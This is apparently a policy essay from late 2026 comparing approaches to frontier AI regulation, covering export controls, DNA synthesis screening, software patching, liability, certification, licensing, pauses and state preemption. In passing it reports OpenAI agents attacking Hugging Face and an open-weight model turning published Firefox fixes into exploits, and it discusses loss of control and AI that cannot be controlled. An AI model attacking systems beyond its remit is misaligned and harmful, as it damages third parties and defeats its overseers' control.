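Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. The chips used for training are an obvious candidate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Yet Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier with that share. An essay in Just Security concludes that export controls can gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because open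 weights and the people who adapt them are spread around the world.

Restricting only American open-weight models would achieve even less. By Raschka's measure, Amazon Ergo was 84 days further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so an attacker who lost access to Ergo could switch to a better model. Hedlin wants the US government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority. These models would give businesses an alternative to Chinese ones, but criminals could still choose the least safe model available.

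The remaining option is an agreement with China. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, and the United States afterwards announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. An incident channel could help contain an attack, but it doesn't oblige any company to test a model before publishing it. A shared minimum period for testing might be a realistic next step, because Z.ai and Moonshot have both voluntarily waited before publishing weights. China also has an interest in such a rule, because it has its own hospitals and power stations to protect.

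### Screening orders for DNA

Governments can also make attacks harder to carry out, whichever model the attacker uses. In biology, the best-developed control of this kind is on synthetic DNA. Researchers send a sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post. *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* (2026) gives prices as low as seven to nine cents per base pair, the unit of DNA length, so a gene of 1,000 base pairs can cost less than $100.

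American sellers had no legal duty to check these orders in January 2026, according to ARI's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), a summary by supporters of a bill that would create that duty. Many companies check anyway, but a buyer refused by nine sellers can still get a dangerous order filled by a tenth that doesn't check, so screening needs to cover every seller.

The US Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), from the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would have the Commerce Department require four kinds of check:

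1. Sequence. The seller compares each order with an official list of sequences of concern, giving priority to those that could create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Officials could add new entries provisionally through a fast procedure.
2. Customer. The seller verifies who the buyer is and whether the purchase is legitimate, because a vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order a listed sequence. Universities with a clean record could get a faster review, and clearly harmless products would be exempt.
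3. Benchtop machines. Some laboratories print DNA on their own equipment. The bill therefore covers companies that make or resell such machines.
4. Split orders. A buyer could divide a sequence among several sellers so that none of them sees the whole. Sellers would report suspicious orders, in a form that protects customers' privacy, to a shared system that looks for matching pieces.

Auditors would test compliance by placing decoy orders at random intervals, and courts could order a company to pay up to $750,000 in damages. Recipients of federal funds could buy only from compliant sellers.

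The bill covers only sales to people in the United States, so a buyer elsewhere could use a foreign seller that doesn't screen. It leaves regulators to decide how the checks would work on a benchtop machine after its sale, and does not mention machines that laboratories already own. A list of known hazards is less useful against a sequence that AI has designed to look unfamiliar while doing the same harm. The bill would rightly fund research on tools that predict what a sequence does, but such predictions are still difficult. Screening also would not stop someone from using natural samples or a state from making its own DNA.

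The bill has unusually broad support. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, endorsed it, and *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that economic interests, security interests and industry expertise all favour it. Congress has still been slow to act. AIP's tracking page, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), showed no action by April beyond the bill's introduction on January 29. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, the regulations would be due a year later. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its draft Biotech Act.

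### Noticing an outbreak and living through it

If prevention fails, the damage depends on how early people notice the outbreak and whether essential services keep running. Anthropic devotes the second half of its June 2026 framework to measures that help with both. It recommends surveillance that can detect any pathogen, for instance by sequencing genetic material in sewage, because tests for known pathogens may miss an engineered one.

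Early detection is valuable because infections multiply. If cases double every four days, noticing an outbreak twelve days sooner lets the response start with an eighth as many infections (2^(12/4) = 8). But a warning helps only if officials act on it, and a system sensitive enough to catch a new pathogen early will also raise false alarms.

Protective equipment can work before anyone has identified the pathogen. A good reusable respirator filters an engineered virus as well as a natural one, so a stockpile could keep nurses, water engineers and grid operators at work in the months before a vaccine exists. Anthropic also recommends factories that can increase production quickly and buildings where airborne diseases spread less easily.

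These measures also protect against natural epidemics, so the money isn't wasted if AI never helps anyone build a weapon. Governments would pay for most of them. Anthropic doesn't propose a levy on AI developers to help fund them, although it argues that their products may increase the danger. Omitting a levy benefits Anthropic, but legislators could still impose one.

### Repairing software before attackers use the flaw

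The cyber equivalent starts with coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details later. Even a prompt fix can expose users for a while, because open-source projects often publish the corrected code before the update reaches people's machines, and anyone can study that code to work out what was wrong. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

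Software makers can close most of that gap by publishing the fix and shipping the update together. This places no burden on AI users and protects against attacks that use any model. Installing updates is harder for infrastructure operators. A water company, for example, may have to stop a pump to do it. Anthropic proposes binding deadlines for critical infrastructure, adjusted to what each sector can manage. It also wants governments to pay for engineers to help operators that can't afford to defend themselves, such as water utilities, regional hospitals and school districts.

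Patching deadlines can't protect systems that no longer receive updates. Anthropic would require suppliers to publish the date on which support ends, and would have governments help operators isolate old equipment and eventually replace it. Replacement is probably the slowest and most expensive of all the cyber measures.

The US government has also tried to organise repairs centrally. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury 30 days to form a voluntary clearinghouse to check reported flaws, avoid duplicate searches and distribute fixes. The clearinghouse opened in mid-July as Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle would rely on existing powers and resources, which suggests it got little new money. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that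 Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs and doesn't order companies to make them.

A month later, experts interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, saw modest value in the clearinghouse. Dan Lorenc, who runs a software security company, thought the government could usefully tell people which flaws matter and what to do about them. Katie Moussouris, who had reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, warned that the centre handling the reports had too few analysts. She also worried that a single store of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers. Alex Stamos, another security executive, saw no need for it and wanted the government to rebuild CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which already had the job.

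Companies may also hesitate to report security flaws because of the legal risk. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that a bank that submits its flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. Congress could fix this by barring the use of these reports in court, without excusing a bank that leaves the flaw unrepaired.

### What these controls cost and how soon they would work

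| Control | Who carries the burden | Who pays | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | DNA sellers, machine makers and their customers | Mostly sellers and customers | Rules due a year after a law passes |
| Disease surveillance | Few people directly | Taxpayers | Years |
| Respirator stockpile | Few people directly | Taxpayers | Years, including extra factory capacity |
| Faster updates | Software makers and operators | The same companies, with public help for small operators | Months for browsers, longer for industrial equipment |
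| Replacing old systems | Infrastructure operators | Operators and taxpayers | Many years |
| Gold Eagle | Volunteers | Existing federal budgets | Opened in six weeks; useful capacity will take longer |

DNA screening is narrower than a model rule because it affects only people who order DNA, while a biology filter on a chatbot can affect anyone who asks about a disease. Screening also covers attackers who never use AI. Faster browser updates are similarly narrow. Surveillance and replacement programmes restrict almost nobody, but they are large, expensive public projects.

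Most of these controls will take longer to put in place than the four to seven months of delay that a rule on closed models is likely to provide for cyberattack capabilities. If Congress waits for a dangerous model before starting, open-weight versions will probably arrive before the controls are ready. DNA screening and faster updates should take priority because they are the quickest to put in place and need the least public money. The slower projects should start at the same time, since defenders get only another few months' notice from each generation of closed models.

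## Narrow rules compared with broader restrictions and with no new rules

DNA screening and faster software updates would be worth having under any AI policy. People disagree far more about what to require of AI developers. Some want no new rules, and some want private bodies to certify developers. Others want the government to license every frontier model, or to ban companies from building the most capable ones.

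### Existing criminal law and lawsuits

Existing law already makes it a crime to break into a hospital's network, whatever tools the intruder uses, or to make a biological weapon. People who would rely on it want prosecutors to pursue the criminals and victims to sue careless developers. Under this approach, developers of harmless models would not need anyone's permission. The best argument for it is that a developer understands its own model better than any official does, and that the prospect of paying damages gives the developer a reason to look for every danger, including those no legislator has thought of.

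That incentive weakens as the possible disaster grows. Suppose a release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so a $200 million precaution that removed the risk would be worth it for society. But a developer worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $50 million, a quarter of what the precaution would cost. The biggest developers have more to lose. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that a May funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion. But after such a disaster, much of that value would probably disappear before any victim received compensation.

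Victims would also have to win in court, which in an ordinary negligence case means showing that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused their loss. The developer will answer that a criminal's deliberate act caused the loss, or that another model would have given the same help. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts hold developers liable for some harms without proof of carelessness, and award extra damages when a small harm could easily have been enormous. A developer would then pay for a catastrophic risk while it still had the money. His proposal is much stronger than current law, but courts or legislatures would have to adopt it, so it hardly supports leaving the law unchanged.

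### Certification in return for legal protection

Under Dean Ball's plan, developers that satisfy a private certifier gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. The protection covers only claims for injury and loss, so civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply. Ball doubts that a traditional regulator could keep up with AI, because he estimates that better methods and cheaper computing together cut the price of a given AI capability about tenfold in a year. A certifier could also pass safety information between competing developers, which might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

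Joining is voluntary, so the plan has to offer developers a better deal than they have now. If lawsuits over misuse are hard to win, protection from them is worth little, and developers have little reason to accept a demanding certifier. Stricter liability would make joining more attractive. Certification and stricter liability therefore work better together, although people often present them as rivals.

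The FRONTIER Act also uses private examiners but makes them compulsory for the largest developers. Under the U.S. House text, an examiner would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had pointed out the weakness and the developer had ignored its advice. That gives examiners a reason to be strict, though the penalty comes only after something has gone wrong. California is moving in a similar direction and will soon certify evaluators that work directly with frontier developers, according to Trahan (2026) in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*.

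### Licensing frontier development

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the best-known early case for licensing. Its two dozen contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argued that frontier models differ from most products in three ways: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and the abilities spread quickly. Governments would therefore need safety standards, information about what developers were doing, and some means of enforcement. The options for enforcement included requiring a licence to release a frontier model, and possibly to develop one, and having an authority punish violations, but the paper did not insist on either.

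The paper's definition covers models that could have dangerous abilities as well as those that do. Many of the precautions apply before anyone knows what a model can do, so Anderljung and colleagues thought regulators should assume that the next generation of leading models would qualify. A narrow rule, by contrast, leaves a model unrestricted once it passes testing. Anderljung and colleagues also suggested that developers might avoid large jumps in ability from one generation to the next, which would slow both harmless and dangerous progress. They conceded that their definition was not precise enough to use in a law.

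Licensing has moved closer to adoption since then. Bullock notes that senior Trump administration officials considered a compulsory system modelled on the approval of new drugs. He counts the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, among the few bold bills in Congress. It would bar developers from releasing advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Anthropic's proposed blocking power is similar to licensing, but it applies to four named risks, while a general licensing office could refuse a model for anything its statute defined as unsafe.

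### A pause, or a ban on superintelligence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter that asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major developer stopped. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement that went further, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it.

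Supporters of a ban argue that nobody knows how to control an AI system much more capable than its makers, that testing its hacking skill won't show whether it can be controlled, and that there may be no second chance if the first attempt at control fails. Their argument doesn't depend on predicting which danger will come first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that only an international ban, enforced through control of advanced chips, would be enough.

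If they are right about the danger, a narrow rule would do almost nothing to prevent it. But nobody can measure in advance whether a training run will produce superintelligence, so a ban would have to rely on a proxy such as training compute, which would miss dangerous models trained efficiently and catch harmless ones. A ban would also delay any medicines and safety research the banned models would have produced, and nobody can say by how much.

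There is a little evidence on short pauses. According to Kahn, OpenAI suspended parts of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and kept some of its largest runs on hold for longer while it added controls. So a leading company can survive pausing some of its work, but OpenAI chose what to stop and when to resume, which a pause imposed by law would not allow.

### Three cases under five regimes

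The narrow rule in this comparison requires large developers to test for listed hazards before release and to maintain effective safeguards. It also lets officials briefly delay the release of a dangerous model, under court supervision.

| Regime | Closed model with strong cyber ability | Foreign open-weight release | Danger on no list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Developer decides; victims may sue later | Police can pursue attackers but hardly the developer | Covered only if some other law applies |
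| Private certification | Works if the developer joins | Developer has little reason to join | Depends on what the certifier looks for |
| Narrow rule | Test leads to safeguards or a short delay | Can't stop it | Missed |
| General licensing | No release without approval | Can't stop it | Officials may refuse the model, if they notice |
| Pause or ban | Model never built, if the pause came in time | Stopped only if the foreign government agrees | New dangers postponed, known or unknown |

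#### The closed cyber model

Under existing law, Anthropic chose to hold back Claude Mythos Preview, but a less careful company could have sold the same model to everyone. Voluntary certification would probably have worked for Anthropic, which already invites outside testing, but a company that expected to fail would not apply.

A narrow rule and a licensing system would both have caught the model, because both would have tested its cyber skills. But under licensing, officials would also have to approve the next frontier model that can't write a working exploit, while a narrow rule would let that model go on sale once the tests were done. Licensing does give some protection against a flawed test, since officials could refuse a model that had passed but still worried them.

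A pause that began early enough would have prevented Mythos Preview. It would also have left the Firefox flaws and thousands of others in place, and criminals would still have had the older models, which were already good at finding flaws.

#### The foreign open-weight model

No American law reaches a Chinese company that publishes its model weights from China. American police can arrest an attacker in Ohio who uses the model, but no regulator can withdraw the published copies. Protection from American lawsuits is no benefit to a developer that doesn't fear them.

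A pause in the United States alone could make matters worse. If Chinese open-weight developers are about five months behind and keep their current pace, they would catch up with paused American developers in about that time. They might slow down, since some of them train on American models' outputs. Still, a six-month pause would use up most or all of the lead that defenders rely on.

An international pause is the only one of the five regimes that could prevent the release. It needs China's consent and a way to check that neither side is training in secret. Large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors could look for, at least until efficient methods made smaller runs dangerous. Without such an agreement, the choice among the other four regimes matters less here than the controls outside the model.

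#### The unlisted danger

Suppose thousands of stockbrokers use agents built on the same model, and a flaw in it makes all the agents sell at once. Share prices fall by $2 trillion, even though nobody has hacked anything and the model has obeyed its users. None of the main proposals for frontier rules lists this hazard. The FRONTIER Act also excludes a fall in the value of shares from its definition of property damage, so the crash would not count as a catastrophe however large it was.

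Existing law handles this case surprisingly well. American exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall far enough, and financial regulators already supervise brokers. Lawsuits would do less, because American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. Officials with a general licensing power could have refused to license the model, but only if an examiner had thought to run thousands of copies against each other. A pause would have stopped a new model with this flaw but would not have affected the models brokers already had.

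So an unlisted danger isn't automatically a reason for a broader AI law. The case for a general power is much stronger where no other regulator oversees the danger. A less burdensome precaution is to make developers report dangers outside the list, with no further duty until legislators decide whether to add them. Trahan wants developers to report near misses as well as serious incidents, which could reveal some of these dangers before they cause much harm.

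### What a narrow rule saves

Critics and supporters disagree about compliance costs, but there is no good public estimate for a frontier rule. The nearest official figure is for the EU's AI Act, which is a different kind of law. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that the Act's requirements would add roughly €6,000 to €7,000, or about 4%, to the cost of an average "high-risk" system costing about €170,000, such as software for sorting job applications. That estimate applies to a large number of systems and is little help in estimating costs for the handful of companies that train frontier models.

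If, for illustration, a frontier developer employed 50 people at $500,000 each to write reports and deal with auditors, it would spend $25 million a year, and five such developers would spend $125 million. Delay can cost far more. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, according to Kahn. If a new model would raise that by 10%, each month of delay would cost the company about $540 million in revenue, before counting what customers lose. Most of the money a narrow rule saves compared with general licensing therefore comes from letting developers release harmless models without waiting for approval.

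Under some proposals, companies would also lose more money by delaying than by defying the rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* gives the maximum penalty in the Great American AI Act draft as $1 million a day, which Anthropic would earn in about eight minutes.

A narrow rule lets defenders and researchers keep more of their tools, since a restriction on exploit writing needn't affect a chemist. If the rule lists specific hazards, a court can also check an official's decision against them. But an official who may refuse any model that seems unsafe can ask for almost anything, as Commerce Secretary Lutnick's remark about "alignment" with American interests showed.

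Legislators find it easier to agree on narrower bills. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), the Republican Scott Franklin praises the bill for covering only a handful of companies, while the Democrat Suhas Subramanyam calls it imperfect but able to pass. But a rule that addresses only a few hazards can still be too burdensome for the companies it covers. NetChoice, a technology industry group that generally supported the earlier draft, objected to its "aggressive auditing regime".

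### What a narrow rule leaves out

Most lists of dangerous capabilities already include loss of control. The bigger problem is that nobody has agreed on how to measure it. The FRONTIER Act partly gets around this by counting any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt. Those reports would provide evidence, but people who favour a ban think the first serious incident could be so catastrophic that there would be no chance to act on it.

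Automated AI research is harder to fit into narrow rules, because its main effect is to shorten the time available for everything else. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) describes an estimate by METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because AI was speeding up the company's own work. At twice the pace, what used to be two years of progress happens between yearly reviews of tests and thresholds, so a rule with a fixed review schedule becomes looser even if nobody amends it. Reviews tied to measured progress would avoid this.

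Modest laws appear to have made stronger ones easier to pass, contrary to the political objection that Congress may pass one modest law, declare the problem solved and not return to it for a decade. State legislatures have so far built on earlier laws. California's disclosure law came first, New York kept a shorter reporting deadline, and Illinois added audits. Trahan now calls the requirements she negotiated last summer "table stakes", although at the time they seemed the most she could hope for.

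Voters' demands are also broader than catastrophic risk. In an exit poll cited in *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The industry lost on 40 of 41 local data-centre measures. People who are angry about data centres or afraid for their jobs will still want action after Congress passes a law on pathogens and exploits. A narrow law is unlikely to end that pressure by itself, but it could if it also stopped the states from acting, so the scope of preemption matters a great deal.

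### Whether the rules would protect the companies that ask for them

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or its largest firms, gets rules that serve its own interests. In August 2026 the investor David Sacks accused Amodei of attempting it. According to Kahn, Sacks thinks Anthropic is using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, which would eliminate startups and open models. Sacks wrote that any AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences. He argued that models would wait in long lines for approval while China imposed no such limits.

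Amodei answered that it depends on what the regulation contains. He said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies, including itself, and favour smaller competitors. He pointed to exemptions for companies with low revenue or training budgets and for models well behind the frontier.

Kahn sided with Amodei on this point, arguing that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though it regulates them heavily and big chains probably find the rules easier to follow. He also noted that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. The restaurant comparison is only partly reassuring, because there are about five American frontier developers and a rule that drove one out would matter far more than the closure of one restaurant. Sacks also has some reason to fear a queue, since the government held back GPT-5.6 for 13 days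 without any licensing law.

Trahan answers the argument about China by saying that California has had a frontier law since January and is still home to many of the leading companies. That is some evidence that disclosure requirements do little harm, but it doesn't show what a system of approvals would do.

Exemptions protect the smallest firms, but companies just above the threshold would spend a larger share of their revenue on compliance than the largest companies. The hypothetical $25 million compliance cost would be 5% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but only 0.04% for one earning $65 billion. A company that has just crossed the threshold is also the most likely new rival to Anthropic. Legislators could reduce this burden by phasing in the duties as a company grows, as the FRONTIER Act's tiers partly do.

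Frazier reports that startups doubt revenue exemptions spare them. Their doubts are plausible, because a startup that builds its product on another company's model suffers when that model is released late or won't answer its customers' questions, and an investor may pay less for a company that will lose its exemption if it succeeds. Frazier advises judging a law more by companies' actual experience than by its exemptions. California's law has been in force for eleven months, so researchers could now ask companies how it has affected them.

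The critics have money at stake too. Gage reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to a political network that opposes this kind of regulation. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman gave it another $25 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Motives therefore don't settle the argument. How much a proposal leaves to officials' judgement is a more useful consideration, because a large company with lobbyists can influence a vague standard much more easily than a published test score. General licensing leaves more to officials' judgement than a narrow rule does, so it is more exposed to capture, and Sacks's criticism fits licensing better.

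### Who may regulate: Congress and the states

The sponsors of the draft act defend preemption on the grounds that a company builds a model in one state and sells it in all fifty. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes them as saying, "Risks created by AI don't stop at state lines." Opponents reply that the states acted while Congress did nothing.

Congress has several times rejected proposals to block state AI laws without replacing them. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. That December, supporters tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* concluded that a policy of little or no AI regulation was a political "nonstarter".

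President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* connects the order to Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) objected that the order defied voters in both Republican and Democratic states. An executive order can't repeal a state law. The government has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, so companies still had to obey the state laws. An analysis on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, called the result "managed conflict".

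#### The three-year bar

The draft act of June 2026 would have gone much further than the order. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have enforced rules on how people use or deploy models, and general laws that apply to AI.

Early accounts differed on which state laws the draft bill would override. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that it would not override the recent laws in Illinois and other states. But Roll Call found that a document from Trahan's office listed the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois among those the bill would "federalize", along with a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

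Bullock expects courts to read the bar broadly. The draft defines development to include choosing training goals, training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. A state might try to avoid the bar by regulating the sale of a model instead, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar move in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had banned the sale of meat from pigs treated in certain ways, and the Court held that the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do.

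On that reading, the bar would cancel a Texas ban on building systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material, as well as parts of Colorado's law on automated decisions. It might also cancel state rules on chatbots for children, if companies could obey them only by changing how they train the model. These laws have little to do with weapons or cyberattacks. Bullock is even more worried about the laws states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when the risks may be greater. He thinks the draft contains the best federal framework so far but that, as written, it would still do more harm than good.

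#### Displacing only what federal law replaces

His alternative is one-to-one preemption. If Congress requires developers to publish safety frameworks, hire auditors and report incidents, it can displace only the state laws that do the same for catastrophic risks. Companies would file one set of reports, and states could still protect children or regulate hiring software. Anthropic takes a similar position but adds that the federal law must be at least as strong as the company's own framework. That condition suits Anthropic, but this doesn't make the principle behind it wrong.

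Congress could instead set a minimum standard that states may exceed. Center for American Progress (2025) cites the Clean Air Act as an example, and distinguishes preemption, which replaces state laws, from a moratorium, which pauses them without requiring a federal standard. For frontier models, letting states go further would keep pressure on Congress to update its rules. It would also let one large state set the standard for the whole country, because a developer can't easily train a separate model for California.

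One-to-one preemption seems to suit a narrow rule better. Duplicate reports add little safety, and a federal agency can see classified weapons evidence that a state can't. But federal law should displace state rules only once the federal duties take effect. The draft would also have ended the authority of CAISI, the federal testing office, after three years, possibly just as the states regained their powers.

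The FRONTIER Act is closer to this approach than the draft was, at least as its sponsors describe it. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says that the bill's uniform standard covers transparency, auditing and catastrophic risk reporting, and that state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees in July 2026 and, like every unfinished bill, lapses when the new Congress meets in January. Trahan is preparing a stronger version. It would place evaluators inside the largest developers, and the government could order specific corrections or pause a model if its developer failed to reduce a catastrophic risk. It would also address AI that improves itself.

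The day after the vote, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicted that a bill requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models, with narrower preemption, would pass within the first few months of 2027. He thought even strict liability for developers might be possible. But Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expected that only a light bill could succeed, because any bill would have to get past a president who prefers light regulation.

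The likely seat counts lend some support to Londono's argument. According to Hashim's election-night figures, Democrats could hold 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. They would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, but 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. Irwin and colleagues found little consensus on AI among the winners, so Democrats may not all vote together.

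Trump may be more willing to sign than his earlier record suggests, because his administration has already restricted two companies' models without a statute. Preemption could be the harder issue. The White House has repeatedly tried to stop state AI laws, and the original bargain between Obernolte and Trahan combined federal oversight with a broad bar on state laws. Democrats now have less reason to accept that bar. The president's response to a bill that displaces only the state duties matching its own would indicate whether he wants a single national standard for frontier models or fewer AI laws overall.
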